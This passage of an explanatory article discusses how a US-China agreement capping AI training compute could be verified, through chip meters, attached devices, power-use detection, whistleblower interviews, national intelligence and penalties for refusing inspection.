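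Confirming those 6.9 million hours is the difficult part. Inspectors might rerun a sample of the company's work on computers that both countries trust, but Scher and Thiergart call such computers "a tall order". Devices attached to the chips could record data traffic or power use without revealing the model, but Baker and colleagues say the devices need more research before they could resist a determined state.

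Meters inside the chips are further from ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most were the least mature. It cites one estimate that a meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. Software can already recognise AI training from power use and similar signals with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on a company trying to disguise its work.

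**Whistleblowers and interviews** need no new technology, so Baker and colleagues expect them to be available soonest. A large training run involves many people, and one of them may talk. How well this works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Each country would also have to exempt these conversations from its espionage and trade secret laws. Beijing would have to go from controlling the holidays of DeepSeek's engineers to letting them meet American interviewers without asking their employer first.

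Each government can make some checks without the other's permission. The US government can test open-weight models, study satellite images of new data centres, follow chip sales and use its spies, and the Chinese government can do much the same. These methods might reveal a hidden data centre, but they are unlikely to show how many operations a particular training run used. Intelligence agencies may also be unwilling to show their evidence, which makes it hard to accuse anyone in public.

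Inspecting a data centre, attaching devices to its chips and interviewing its staff require a government that can make a private company cooperate. This takes less control than making the company obey a cap every day for years, and failure is easier to see. If Google or Alibaba locked out the inspectors, the other country would know within hours and would not have to prove what was inside. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.
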